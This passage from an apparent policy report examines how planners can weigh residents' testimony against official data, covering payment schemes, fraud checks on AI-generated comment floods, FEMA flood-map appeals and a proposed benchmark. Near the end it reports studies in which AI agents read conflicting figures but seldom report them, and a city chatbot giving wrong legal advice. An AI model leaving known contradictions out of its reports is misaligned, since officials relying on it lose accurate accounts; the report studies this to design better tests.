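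3. They score the adjusted prediction, *y*, against the answer of a third person, Sunil. The score is 2*y* − *y*² if Sunil said yes and 1 − *y*² if he said no.
4. They use the same formula to score Meena's own prediction against Sunil's answer, and pay her according to the sum of the two scores.

For the adjusted prediction, a yes from Meena scores 0.84 if Sunil also says yes and 0.64 if he says no. A no from her scores 0.36 if he says yes and 0.96 if he says no. If she thinks Sunil is 70 percent likely to say yes, her average score is 0.78 for answering yes and 0.54 for answering no. The two answers have the same average score when that chance is 40 percent, which was Ravi's prediction.

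Meena doesn't know what Ravi predicted, but she has information that he lacked. If she has seen that Asha's shop is always busy, Sunil has probably noticed something similar, so Ravi's prediction would have been higher if he had known what Meena saw. An honest yes moves his prediction in the right direction. Her own prediction scores highest, on average, when she reports what she really expects. Honesty is therefore Meena's best strategy as long as the others are honest too.

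Participants didn't have to understand this arithmetic. The researchers treated each ranking as a series of yes-or-no questions and had people place coins to show how they expected others to rank each neighbor. They told participants that honest answers would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage.

When grants were at stake, the payments more than doubled accuracy, according to *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary from J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials of anti-poverty programs. The payments also reduced favoritism toward relatives and close friends, but did little to improve people's reports about themselves. Letting neighbors see one another's rankings improved accuracy only when nothing was at stake. J-PAL puts the cost of collecting and rewarding this information at about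 40 rupees, or 70 cents, per loan.

The rule can be gamed because it never compares an answer with the facts. If everyone agrees to say yes and predicts that everyone will, they all get the maximum score, whatever Asha earns. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an online experiment with a simpler rule of this kind. Participants could see the possible payments and soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. In Amravati, people answered behind privacy screens. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) also found in a field test that people maximized their expected earnings by being truthful.

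The rule is harder to apply in a planning dispute, because residents organizing against a road will talk to one another before they answer, and much local testimony concerns people's own homes, where the payments helped least. The rule seems better suited to a survey that asks people separately about their neighbors, for example to find out which households most need aid after a flood.

### Checks and what they cost honest residents

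The most obvious defense is to confirm that a person exists and knows the place. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor quoted in Planning Magazine, suggests asking for a ZIP code or the person's stake in the issue, and perhaps letting people comment anonymously once someone has validated them. An honest resident can answer in seconds, but these questions probably won't stop a professional campaign. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in Southern California from its own database, and a company with such a list may well have their ZIP codes.

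Requiring stricter proof of residence would stop more fake reports, but it would also exclude more real residents. A lodger's name may not be on any bill, and a family in an informal settlement may have no official address. Someone renting an illegal basement apartment may know more than anyone about basement flooding but could lose their home by giving their name. A tenants' group or clinic could confirm that such a person lives there without passing on the name, although this would give the group or clinic some power over who gets heard.

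Contacting people afterward is easier on them, but the city shouldn't treat silence as proof of fabrication. In Southern California, 167 of the 172 people didn't reply. If the agency had discounted them all, it would have thrown out comments from people who work nights, distrust unexpected messages from officials or don't read English. A phone call in the person's own language would be a fairer test. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets people search the Southern California comments for their own names. Honest senders don't have to do anything, but the tool works only if people whose names were misused think to look.

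Requiring people to appear in person would keep out most bots, but it would also take away much of the access that online comment gave carers, shift workers and disabled people. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* cites a study of 115 California cities, which found that people who speak at hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than the average resident.

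Software can detect shared wording in reports without asking residents for anything, and this check works best when combined with data on timing and sender addresses. *Attack of the bots* describes an online health survey that received 13 responses in six months, then more than 500 in an hour after somebody posted the link on social media. Twenty-four respondents gave the same answer, word for word, to a question about their feelings. AI makes the check less reliable because it can write a different letter for every name.

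Honest people also send similarly worded messages, for example when a tenants' association circulates a template or one bilingual teenager writes for the whole street. Many people now get help from AI. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, quotes a British caseworker's estimate that AI played some part in about half the emails to one member of parliament's office. Similar wording is a good reason to treat messages as having one origin until someone has asked the senders what each of them saw, but not to delete them. Grouping the messages is especially useful before a language model reads them, since models tend to give more weight to repeated text.

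For the same reason, AI authorship is a poor test of fraud. Iain Gilbey, a planning lawyer at Pinsent Masons, proposes that councils accept submissions only with a declaration of whether AI helped to write them. That does little harm unless officials hold a "yes" against the sender, which would penalize people who needed help with the official language. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Its sponsor wants to establish that an AI system isn't a member of the public. That seems right, but a resident who used AI to translate a report of a blocked drain is still a member of the public.

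A city can also ask for details it can check, such as where the water was, when, and how high it came on which wall. A liar can invent details, but each one gives an inspector another chance to catch the lie. Providing them is harder for people who have little time, have no camera phone or don't know the official language well. They would find it easier to answer a few short questions by voice.

Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over requests for official environmental information, now accepts them only by web form or post. Officials hoped the form would reduce long AI-generated submissions, because they might miss the actual complaint in them. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that one official wanted exceptions for people who weren't "tech savvy", another raised concerns about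 accessibility, and a third pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into the form. The change may make appeals easier to read, but it took away a convenient option for everyone.

An incomplete answer is also weak evidence of fraud. In *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*, researchers surveying people with Long COVID kept 17 percent of the responses in the first round and 49 percent in the second. They discarded many responses as incomplete, but an exhausted patient could easily have abandoned the questionnaire halfway through.

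Visiting a random sample of the sites is usually the fairest way to check reports about physical conditions. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) distinguish such spot checks, which compare some of a person's answers with known ground truth, from methods that only compare people's answers with one another. Suppose a city receives several hundred similarly worded reports of blocked drains. If 10 percent are false, 20 random visits have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false report. Residents don't have to provide documents or speak a particular language, and the city pays for the visits.

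Visits can burden residents too. Someone may lose a shift waiting for the inspector, or fear that the inspector will report an illegal apartment. The city can reduce these problems by inspecting from the street where possible and keeping the visits separate from housing enforcement. Visits also work badly for temporary conditions, such as a flood that has drained or a bedroom that was cold last night.

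How much checking a report needs depends on what the city will do with it. If the city will only send a crew to look at a culvert, the visit will check the report, so nobody has to prove who they are. More checking makes sense when a report alone could release money or change a vote.

### Does possible fraud justify ignoring testimony?

An official could argue that, because fakes are now so easy to produce, the safe course is to rely on measurements and ignore emailed reports. That is reasonable for an unverified tally. If an agency can't tell whether 20,000 emails came from 20,000 people or one company, it should give the number almost no weight.

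The argument fails for reports that someone can check. It also fails where the fakes can be separated from the rest. After officials removed the fraudulent responses to the vape consultation, about 28,000 valid ones remained, and ignoring every response would have excluded the people who sent them.

Ignoring all testimony whenever fakes appear would also reward the people who send them. A company that wanted a city to stop listening to the company's neighbors could simply flood the inbox with fake messages on either side of the issue. In Forsyth County, one commissioner thought the emails had hurt the pipeline's cause, and an opponent of another project could provoke the same reaction by sending crude messages in its favor.

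People with a stake in the outcome also produce official data. *Gas Giants Ghostwrote Letters Of Support From Elected Officials*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes emails showing that Williams and another pipeline company drafted letters, signed by local politicians, that praised the companies' projects to federal regulators. Adams reports in *U.S. Forest Service emails reveal FERC influence on pipeline decision* that Forest Service officials deferred to another agency rather than contradict it on a pipeline's environmental effects. Treating the two agencies as independent sources would have meant counting one opinion twice.

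Professionals respond to incentives much as neighbors do. Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which loan officers withheld useful endorsements of their borrowers unless their pay rewarded them for it. In Southern California, the agency that drafted the gas-appliance rules also produced the estimate that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The agency's stake in the rules doesn't make its estimate wrong, just as a tenant's wish for more heat doesn't make a report of a cold bedroom false. But because of that stake, the agency should publish its method and let someone else rerun the numbers, as it would want to check a resident's report with a visit.

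## When should a system act, ask, check or hand the decision to a person?

A developer applies to build homes on a field. The city's flood model gives the field a 5 percent chance of flooding, but a neighbor says it was under water last winter. Planners often don't need to decide which account to believe, because the best next step is the same either way.

### The cost of being wrong

Suppose that approving homes on a field that floods costs 100, in whatever unit the city likes. Refusing a field that stays dry costs 20, since the town goes without the homes. The right decision costs nothing. A site visit costs 2 and, for now, always reveals the truth. If *p* is the probability that the field floods, the average costs are:

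approve without a visit: 100 × *p*

refuse without a visit: 20 × (1 − *p*)

visit, then decide: 2

A visit is the cheapest choice when *p* is between 2 and 90 percent. Approving is cheaper below that range, and refusing is cheaper above it.

The model's estimate of 5 percent falls in that range. With the reporting rates from the flooded-street example, the neighbor's report would raise the estimate to 51 percent, or to about 77 percent if the city allowed for a faulty model, and both figures are also in the range. An official should therefore order the visit whether they trust the model or the neighbor. The city should have ordered it even before the neighbor's report, because the 5 percent estimate was already in the range.

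If nobody could visit, the city should approve when *p* is below one in six and refuse when it is higher. The decision would then depend on whom the officials believed, because the model's figure supports approval and the neighbor's report supports refusal.

The same arithmetic shows which sites to inspect first when there are too few inspectors to visit them all. A visit saves about 15 at a site with a one-in-six chance of flooding, 8 at a site with a 51 percent chance, and 3 at a site with a 5 percent chance. Inspectors should start where the choice between acting and not acting is closest, even if a flood is more likely elsewhere.

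The calculation assumes that one person pays all the costs, but the city pays for the visit, while the families who buy the homes bear most of the cost of a flood. A city that considers only its own budget will visit too rarely. Charging the developer for the visit would partly fix that.

### Slow checks, bad checks and harm that can't be undone

If waiting for the visit does harm, the city should add that harm to the cost of the visit. At a total cost of 10, the visit is the best choice only when the city's current estimate is between 10 and 50 percent. At 17 or more, the visit is never worthwhile, and the city should act on its current estimate.

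In an emergency, there is usually no time to check before acting. If water will reach a road in an hour and the nearest crew is two hours away, the city has to decide before the crew arrives. It can still choose an action it can reverse, such as closing the road now and reopening it if the crew finds it dry.

A check is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision, so an unreliable check is useful in fewer cases than a reliable one. Suppose the inspector comes in a dry summer, misses one in five of the sites that flood, and wrongly reports that one in ten of the other sites will flood. The visit is then the best option only if the chance of flooding beforehand is between about 5 and 42 percent. If that chance is 51 percent, a finding of "dry" would still leave a 19 percent chance of flooding. This is above the one-in-six threshold for refusal, so the city would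 refuse whatever the inspector found.

Asking the neighbor a question is often the cheapest check. If a question costs 0.1, it covers that cost when one answer in 20 makes the visit unnecessary, for instance because it includes a dated photograph of the field under water. The answer can also show the inspector where to look. But each extra question takes up a resident's time, and some people will give up, so a system should ask only what could affect its next step.

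Irreversible harm widens the range of probabilities that justify a visit. If people could drown in the homes and the city rates the harm at 10,000 instead of 100, a visit is worthwhile at any probability above 0.02 percent. Few flood models can justify a probability lower than that for a single field, so nearly every such application needs a visit.

Refusing is usually easier to reverse than building, which is a reason to refuse for now when in doubt. But refusing isn't always safe, because funding for the homes may lapse and a delay can do lasting damage, as Malawi's late insurance payout did.

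### How a model learns to pass on a case

Selective prediction is one of the two main ways machine-learning researchers have developed for a model to hand over a decision. The model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 sites as safe or unsafe to build on. It classifies 700 of them with high confidence and misclassifies 2 percent of those, or 14 sites. Its confidence is low for the other 300, and it would misclassify a quarter of them, or 75. If it answers only the high-confidence cases, its coverage is 70 percent and its selective risk is 2 percent.

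Those figures leave out what happens to the 300 sites the model hands to a planning officer. If the officer is wrong about 30 percent of them, the officer makes 90 mistakes where the model would have made 75. A system shouldn't hand a case to someone who will do worse just because it is unsure.

Learning to defer, the other approach, takes the person's ability into account. Developers collect past cases for which they know the person's decision and the true outcome. They train the model to choose between answering and passing, with these costs:

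answer: 1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right

pass: 1 if the person is wrong, 0 if they are right, plus the cost of the person's time

A model trained this way should hand a case to the person when the person is more likely to be right, by enough to justify the time. Suppose 100 of the 300 sites are rural and 200 are urban. The officer knows the rural roads well and would be wrong about only 10 of the rural sites, but about 80 of the urban ones. If the model would be wrong about a quarter of each group, it should hand over only the rural sites. The total is then 74 mistakes, compared with 89 if the model decides everything and 104 if the officer takes all 300.

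Neither method works well when outdated data make the model confident. If the drainage register lists a collapsed culvert as clear, the model may estimate a 98 percent chance that the site is safe, so it won't refer the case to a person. A contradiction from someone who has seen the culvert should therefore trigger a review, however confident the model is.

The bigger weakness is that the person who receives the case may see only the data the system already has. An officer who gets only the model's score and the same drainage register cannot tell that the culvert has collapsed. Sending the case to that officer adds no information and may add errors, since most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did. The officer's past record can also mislead. If officers used to drive the rural roads and now work from files, a model trained on their old decisions will overestimate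 how reliable they are now.

Handing the decision to a person makes sense when that person has information the system lacks, can find out more, or has the authority to weigh the consequences. The officer may never have seen the field but can send someone to check it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) lists similar conditions for meaningful control: officials need enough understanding to question an output, time to consider it, and authority to depart from it.

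The same article describes New York's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told users that they could withhold employees' tips. The city pointed to disclaimers about inaccurate answers, which left users to do the checking, but only someone who already knew the law could have spotted the mistake.

### What a conflict flag should contain

A conflict flag is an explicit notice that two sources disagree. It saves the person who receives the case from having to discover the disagreement. "Resident disputes flood data" would technically be a flag, but an official couldn't do much with it. For the disputed field, a useful one might look like this:

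| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| What the data show | 5% chance of flooding; model run in 2021 on a 2018 ground survey |
| What the resident reports | Water across the lower end for two days in January 2026, seen from an upstairs window |
| Scale of each claim | The model gives one figure for the whole field; the resident describes about a third of it |
| Likely kind of contradiction | Difference of scale, or a change to the drains since 2018 |
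| What depends on it | An application for 12 homes |
| What would resolve it | Look for silt at the lower end; check the drains against the 2018 survey |
| Who answers, and by when | The duty drainage engineer, by December 18 |
| If nobody answers | The application stays on hold and goes to the head of planning |

Who should receive the flag depends on the likely kind of contradiction. An engineer can remeasure the ground or rerun the model with a different assumption, but can't settle a dispute about what counts as a flood. That flag should go to whoever is responsible for the policy. The system may be wrong about the kind of contradiction, so the flag should present it as a guess.

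The flag also needs a default for when the deadline passes. Without one, ignoring the flag amounts to deciding for the existing data.

FEMA keeps a record of this sort for disputes over its flood maps. Its *Guidance for Flood Risk Analysis and Mapping, Appeal and Comment Processing* (2023) requires staff to log each dispute's type, status and basis, whether the data were sufficient, and the dates of receipt and acknowledgment, and to update the status every month until they resolve the case. This helps staff keep track of every dispute, but the listed fields don't include what evidence would resolve it, which is what an official deciding the next step most needs.

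A serious objection is that officials will ignore flags if there are too many. Suppose a system raises 500 flags a month, 20 of them matter, and staff have time to review 50. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the 20. If the system instead holds back 400 flags that look trivial, including five that matter, staff who review 50 of the remaining 100 will find seven or eight. Staff can therefore find more of the important conflicts when the system raises fewer flags, even though it hides some of those conflicts.

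So the objection is right about flagging every disagreement, but it doesn't justify having no flags. A system can interrupt someone only when their answer could change a pending decision, and log the other disagreements. It can combine 30 complaints into one flag if they probably come from the same unmapped drain. Staff should check a random sample of the disagreements it didn't flag, as with complaints that a city closed without a visit.

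### Appealing against a federal flood map

*Appeals from Proposed Flood Elevation Determinations*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives owners and tenants 90 days to file a written appeal with their local government if they think a proposed flood map would harm their property rights. Local officials collect the appeals, decide whether the community will appeal in its own name, and forward everything to FEMA.

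The only permitted ground for appealing a proposed FEMA flood map is that it is scientifically or technically incorrect. The evidence required depends on the kind of mistake. According to FEMA's *Appeals and Comments* (2024), someone who finds an arithmetic error only has to point it out, and FEMA will redo the calculation. Someone who disputes an elevation has to supply the correct one, certified by an engineer or surveyor. Someone who disputes the method has to supply a complete alternative analysis, with redrawn flood boundaries and an explanation of why it is better.

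FEMA would normally treat a neighbor's account of water in a field as a comment instead of an appeal. It classifies a submission as a comment if it lacks adequate supporting data or a required certification, or arrives outside the 90-day appeal period. FEMA promises to assess comments too, but they don't give the community access to the outside panel that can overrule the agency.

Some of this strictness is reasonable, since one resident's memory can't establish how high the water would reach in the flood the maps use, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. But a resident can know that the map is missing a drain. As with the smoke model in Barry, whoever already has the model could then rerun it, much as FEMA redoes the calculation after an arithmetic error.

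The outside panel has five experts, none of them FEMA employees. Under *The Public Health and Welfare* in the U.S. Code, a community can request a panel after 60 days of consultation with the agency. The panel has 90 days to side with either the community or FEMA on each point, and may not propose its own answer. Its decision binds the community. FEMA can reject the decision only if following it would break the law or leave a substantial flood risk off the map, and must explain why in writing.

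The panel makes the agency answer to someone else, which is valuable, but it must base its decision on data the two sides have already supplied. Its members can't inspect the site, so if both analyses omit the same drain, even five excellent hydrologists will have to choose between two wrong maps.

Appeals are also slow and expensive. According to Palm Beach County's *Flood Information*, the county began preparing technical evidence in 2021 against maps that FEMA had published in December 2019. FEMA refused the county's modeling changes in January 2023, and the county asked for a panel. Since 1977, federal law has provided for repaying engineers' and surveyors' fees after a successful appeal, but appellants have to pay them first. Some people can't even begin to dispute a map. *Using community-based flood maps to explain flood hazards in Northland, New Zealand* (Auliagisni, Wilkinson and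 Elkharboutly, 2022) found that the official maps there were hard to obtain and understand.

A demanding procedure doesn't guarantee a safe result either. Property owners can also ask FEMA to amend a map already in force. *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map* (Foley, Keller and Mustian, 2025) reports that FEMA granted such requests for 30 buildings at a girls' summer camp in Texas between 2013 and 2020. In July 2025 a flood killed at least 27 campers and counselors there. It was far more severe than the flood on the map, so leaving the buildings in the zone might not have saved anyone. But some of the exempted buildings were within two feet of the mapped flood level, by the camp's calculations.

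Sarah Pralle, a political scientist who studies these decisions, told Foley and colleagues that FEMA approves about 90 percent of amendment requests. Owners who have to pay an engineer will mostly apply when they expect to win, so the high approval rate doesn't show that FEMA is careless. A study by Pralle and Devin Lea of more than 20,000 buildings removed from the maps is more worrying. It found that removals were more common where property values were higher and more of the residents were white. If poorer owners have equally good cases but can't afford to make them, the maps will be less accurate in their neighborhoods.

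The building example suggests that the two kinds of challenge deserve different standards. Someone who says a supposedly dry field floods only has to raise the probability of flooding above 2 percent to justify a visit, while a developer who says a supposedly wet field is dry would have to bring it below 2 percent to get approval without one.

### A right to a reply

US agencies that make rules generally have to respond to significant public comments, though not to each one separately. FEMA's duties on flood maps are more specific. It must acknowledge a submission in writing, evaluate it and send a letter explaining the outcome, and the community then has 30 days to respond. If FEMA has received no objections to the map, it must confirm that in writing too, so a community whose letter went missing can find out that it never arrived. The acknowledgment goes to local officials, so a resident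 who made a submission may hear nothing unless the officials pass it on.

On November 4, 2026, the UN's International Telecommunication Union and its program for cities, UN-Habitat, launched a toolbox of general advice on AI for mayors and planners. *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) lists the toolbox's four core rules. Cities should start with the problem instead of the technology, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, strengthen safeguards as the possible impact grows, and accept that not using an AI system can be the responsible choice.

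According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the toolbox recommends human points of contact, offline access to essential services, and complaints procedures that lead to someone with the authority to act. It calls for light safeguards on routine drafting. For uses such as allocating housing or running critical infrastructure, it recommends independent review and mandatory consultation with the people affected. ITU has also published a companion guide to AI agents in cities, with four tiers of risk.

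These recommendations would help the neighbor with the flooded field more than FEMA's procedure would, because the neighbor wouldn't need an engineer's help to reach someone who could act. But the toolbox is guidance, so a resident can't enforce it in court. There is also no evidence yet of how well it works. U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities* names Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad as the first pilot cities and invites others to test the guidelines in 2027.

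### Portland's abandoned travel model

Officials can have the understanding, time and authority to question a system and still be unable to judge it. This happened to planners in Portland, Oregon, who hired Replica to simulate how people travel around the region. Replica, which began inside Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, used phone location data and other sources to create an artificial population whose movements were supposed to match the real population's. Gansky (2025), in *The Politics of AI Systems are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains*, reconstructed the project from more than 1,500 pages of emails released under public records law.

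The planners collected ground-truth data such as travel surveys, pedestrian counts and ridership figures. They gave Replica the larger part to calibrate its model and kept the rest to test it. The contract limited how far the model could differ from those figures. If Replica couldn't correct a failure to meet the limits, either side could end the contract and the planners would get a full refund.

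The model failed to meet the criteria, and Replica proposed changing them. In July 2020 the planners refused and moved to terminate the contract. Replica blamed the planners for supplying too little ground-truth data. The planners replied that Replica hadn't raised the problem until March 2020 and had lost track of some of the data they had sent it.

The planners could reject the model without seeing inside it because they had kept back data to test it with, but they couldn't work out which of its results they could still use. When they asked for margins of error, Replica gave them ratings of which uses it would recommend. They also asked where, roughly, the phones in the data came from, to check that rural residents and communities of color were properly represented. Replica didn't tell them, citing confidentiality agreements with its suppliers and its own trade secrets. The company had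 also changed its data sources without notice, which invalidated most of the demographic tests in the contract.

If a resident of a rural road had told the planners that the model missed most of the traffic there, the planners would have needed to know how many phones from that area were in the data. The resident was probably right if there were few, while the planners would have had more reason to doubt the report if there were plenty. Without knowing this, they couldn't have filled in the "likely kind of contradiction" on a conflict flag, and handing them the decision would have achieved little.

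Reviewers don't need access to all the data. Releasing individual phone records would have violated the privacy the planners were trying to protect, and they asked only for totals. A public body can disclose much more when the data aren't personal. People appealing a FEMA flood map, for example, can request the inputs and outputs of the agency's model, and anyone who proposes a different model must make it available to everyone the map affects. A city could require similar disclosure in its contracts, including margins of error and notice of any change in the data. These terms are much easier to get before signing than after a dispute has begun.

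### Who has the last word?

When a system hands a decision to a person, the usual choice is an elected or appointed official. In Riga, software helps prepare evidence of traffic offenses, but a police inspector decides the penalty, according to Cities Today's *How European cities are making AI work for people*. The case for officials is that voters can remove them, courts can overrule them, and they have to weigh one neighborhood's needs against another's. But officials may answer mainly to people who vote or donate. County officials in Texas let a camp expand beside a river in a region known as flash flood alley.

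Giving experts the last word makes more sense for factual questions, and the flood-map panel comes close to doing so. An independent hydrologist has less reason than a mayor to want a particular answer. But a hydrologist has no special authority to decide how much risk a given number of homes is worth, or to set the figures of 100 and 20 in the building example, which express a judgment about what matters.

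In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing*, former Indianapolis mayor Stephen Goldsmith recalls opening a park in the 1990s and finding older neighbors angry that the basketball courts, which were noisy at night, were on their side. No measurement would have settled the dispute, because nobody had the facts wrong. Goldsmith now wants cities to use AI to give residents and officials the same information so that they can explore options as partners. That could have revealed the problem before the city built the courts, but someone would still have had to choose which side got the noise.

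The affected community has a strong claim to make that choice because it will live with the result, but it is hard to decide who belongs to it. The people who would buy homes on the disputed field don't live there yet, and the families who would get the floodwater if the city built a wall live downstream. Current residents might also oppose the homes because they don't want new neighbors, and giving them the final say would let them block the homes without any evidence about flooding.

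Indigenous peoples have a different kind of claim, based on their rights to their lands and to self-government. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to consult them "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their territories. Many Indigenous organizations take this to include a right to refuse, while some governments read it as a duty to seek agreement in good faith, after which the state may still decide whether to approve the project. The Declaration isn't a binding treaty, so whether a people can refuse a project depends largely on national law and on treaties with particular peoples.

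It seems best to divide the decision. Whoever can check a fact should settle it, and accountable officials should set the costs in public after hearing from the people who will bear them. Software can send an inspector without asking anyone, since a wasted trip costs 2, but it shouldn't approve the homes.

Where a people holds a right to consent, a planning system has to treat their refusal differently from their testimony. If they report that a valley floods, the system can weigh the report as evidence and an inspector can check it. If they refuse to let anyone build in the valley, they are making a decision rather than a claim about water, so the system can't weigh the refusal as evidence, and it still stands if an inspector finds the valley dry.

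## How could this behavior be tested?

No published benchmark seems to test whether a language model can weigh a resident's report against official data when either could be wrong. Several benchmarks test part of this ability, and a full test could build on them.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on UPBench, a set of 405 planning questions based on professional exams and graduate courses in the United States and China. The five question formats involve choosing one correct statement, choosing several, working through a scenario, judging a statement true or false, and supplying a technical term. None of these formats presents local testimony that contradicts the data. The questions also have answers that a textbook can settle, such as whether towns usually grow without planning guidance, whereas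 checking local testimony about a culvert requires a site visit.

The closest test in UPBench is a scenario about a zoning exception that would allow affordable housing but change a neighborhood. Deng and colleagues criticize models for listing the considerations without recommending anything. But the scenario poses a conflict of values, and a system that leaves such a choice to officials may be doing the right thing. Most of the 25 models tested were small open ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform.

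Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Kierston & KierstonBench*, did include witnesses. They simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the phone, bank and license-plate records they would leave, then had 16 models investigate staged incidents. Because the city is simulated, the researchers know exactly what happened. In three of the 32 tasks, someone gives the authorities an account that the records contradict. Five of the 16 models got full marks on all three. But the account is always false, and in at least two of these tasks the person giving it is the culprit, so a model could do well by suspecting whoever gave the account.

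*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with conflicting information. In one group, the user states something false, such as that sushi comes from Korea. In another, a customer gives a name that doesn't match the account. The user is always wrong in both groups, so an agent that distrusted every user would look careful. In the third group, the agent has to notice that a record is out of date.

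Other benchmarks use documents that contradict each other. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 contradictory figures in business files that AI agents had to review for risks. Agents working alone read both figures in about half the cases but reported the contradiction in only 16 percent. When a lead agent had to leave all the reading to other agents, the reporting rate fell to 13 percent, because those agents often left one of the two figures out of their reports. This method measures well how often agents fail to flag a conflict, but the score covers only the planted conflicts, so false flags don't count against an agent.

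*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed conflicts and false alarms, using 1,280 claims on which the documents conflict and 1,013 on which they don't. When told to compare each claim with each document, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 90 percent of the conflicts, and 98 percent of the conflicts it flagged were real. Models may therefore recognize contradictions far more often than they mention them, although the two studies used different models and tasks. A realistic test shouldn't tell the model to look for conflicts. *ConflictScore* also counts all documents equally, whether or not the writers saw what they describe.

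Other benchmarks measure whether models ask questions or decline to answer. In *AM-Bench* (2026), each of 48 tasks has a complete version and six versions with something missing or ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs cases where an agent should hold back with similar ones where it should act, so it can detect agents that always hold back. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes false premises and outdated information, but a planning system needs more options than answering or declining, such as asking the resident, sending an inspector or passing the case to an official.

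A test should measure whether a model's questions are useful, not just how many it asks. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), models asked 609 questions, of which 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out and 53 percent were about one the user had already stated. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models ask less when they have retrieved documents, whether or not the user's question is ambiguous. A planning test should therefore supply a realistic set of city records, since a model that asks good questions without them may stop asking once it has them.

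The closest precedent for a full test is *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026). The researchers wrote 500 scenarios about conflicting reports and changed one feature at a time. In one comparison, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, and the researchers then swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source at least 99 percent of the time, but the swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and had no effect on Qwen's. A test therefore has to measure whether a fact affects a model's choices, as well as whether the model can identify that fact.

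The models in that study had to choose one answer, which can hide overconfidence. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the better source would be right in seven of eight such disagreements. A model should choose that source's answer every time but give it only an 88 percent chance of being right. Asking the model for a probability would show whether its confidence matches that figure.

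### Collecting the disputes

The first step is to collect disputes that someone later settled by checking. Good sources include inspections of reported drains and flood reports from streets with sensors. Each file should contain what the data showed and when, what the person reported and how they knew, and what the check found. The collection should exclude famous cases in which the person turned out to be right, because people remember those cases for their outcome.

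The check has to be independent of both the testimony and the system's data. If an office closed a complaint without a visit, that complaint doesn't count as settled, because using the closure as ground truth would reward a model for repeating the office's mistakes.

The witness should be right in half of the disputes and the data in the other half. The test set should also include cases where both are right, such as when the flood model describes a whole field and the resident describes one corner. It should include ordinary cases with no contradiction as well, to measure false flags and to keep a model from assuming that every file contains a dispute.

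Deleting the last page of a case file is not enough to hide the outcome, because an official who already knew it may have written "alleged flooding" elsewhere in the file or recorded a confirmed report in more detail. To check for such clues, the testers can remove what each side claimed and see whether a model can still identify the correct side more than half the time.

The set should be fairly large, because with 100 disputes in each half, a model that is right 75 percent of the time could easily score from 67 to 83 percent on one half.

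The model first estimates the probability that the resident's claim is true, using only the data file. In a separate conversation, it gets the same file with the resident's report added, estimates the probability again and chooses what to do. If it asks the resident a question, the tester answers from the file or says the resident doesn't know.

### Changing one thing at a time

The testers then make copies of each file, each of which differs from the original in one respect, so any consistent change in the answers must come from that difference.

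| What changes | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name or address that suggests a different social group | No change |
| Wording | Plain or formal, with the same facts and the same certainty | No change |
| How the person knows | Saw the water, or heard about it from a neighbor | The firsthand report counts for more |
| Age of the data | A survey from last month, or from 2018 | The report counts for more against the old survey |
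| Independence | Three people who each looked, or one who looked and two who repeated it | The three independent reports count for more |
| Stakes | An application for a shed, or for 12 homes | Same estimate, but more checking for the homes |

The number of homes doesn't affect whether the field floods. A system could easily raise its estimate of the chance of a flood because of the homes, which would look prudent but would confuse how likely a flood is with how bad it would be.

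The files in the identity comparison should state how the person knows, which leaves a name with little or nothing to add.

Copied reports also make a file longer, and length alone might affect the answer. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) controlled for this by comparing a prompt that contained copies with one that contained more independent evidence but had the same number of records and the same amount of text. Tests should also randomize the order of the documents, because Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that order had a large effect on some models, although almost none on GPT-6 Sol.

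Testers can check whether the model noticed the change by asking it a follow-up question in a separate conversation. When Guan asked GPT-5 how often the better river forecaster had been right, its answers averaged about 14 out of 20, but the true number was 18. A model may underuse a track record partly because it misreads the record, and a clearer table could fix that.

Changing a fact in the file of a real dispute makes the case partly invented. If the real witness saw the water but the altered file says they only heard about it, the outcome doesn't show how often secondhand reports are right. Testers should therefore use the altered files only to measure how far the estimate moves, and score accuracy on the originals.

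Changing one thing at a time can also miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. A model might treat two names alike when both people saw the flood but differently when both heard about it. Testing every combination of six changes takes 64 versions of each dispute, compared with seven for the simpler design. Adding one version to those seven that changes both the person's identity and how they know covers the combination where unfair treatment is most likely to be missed.

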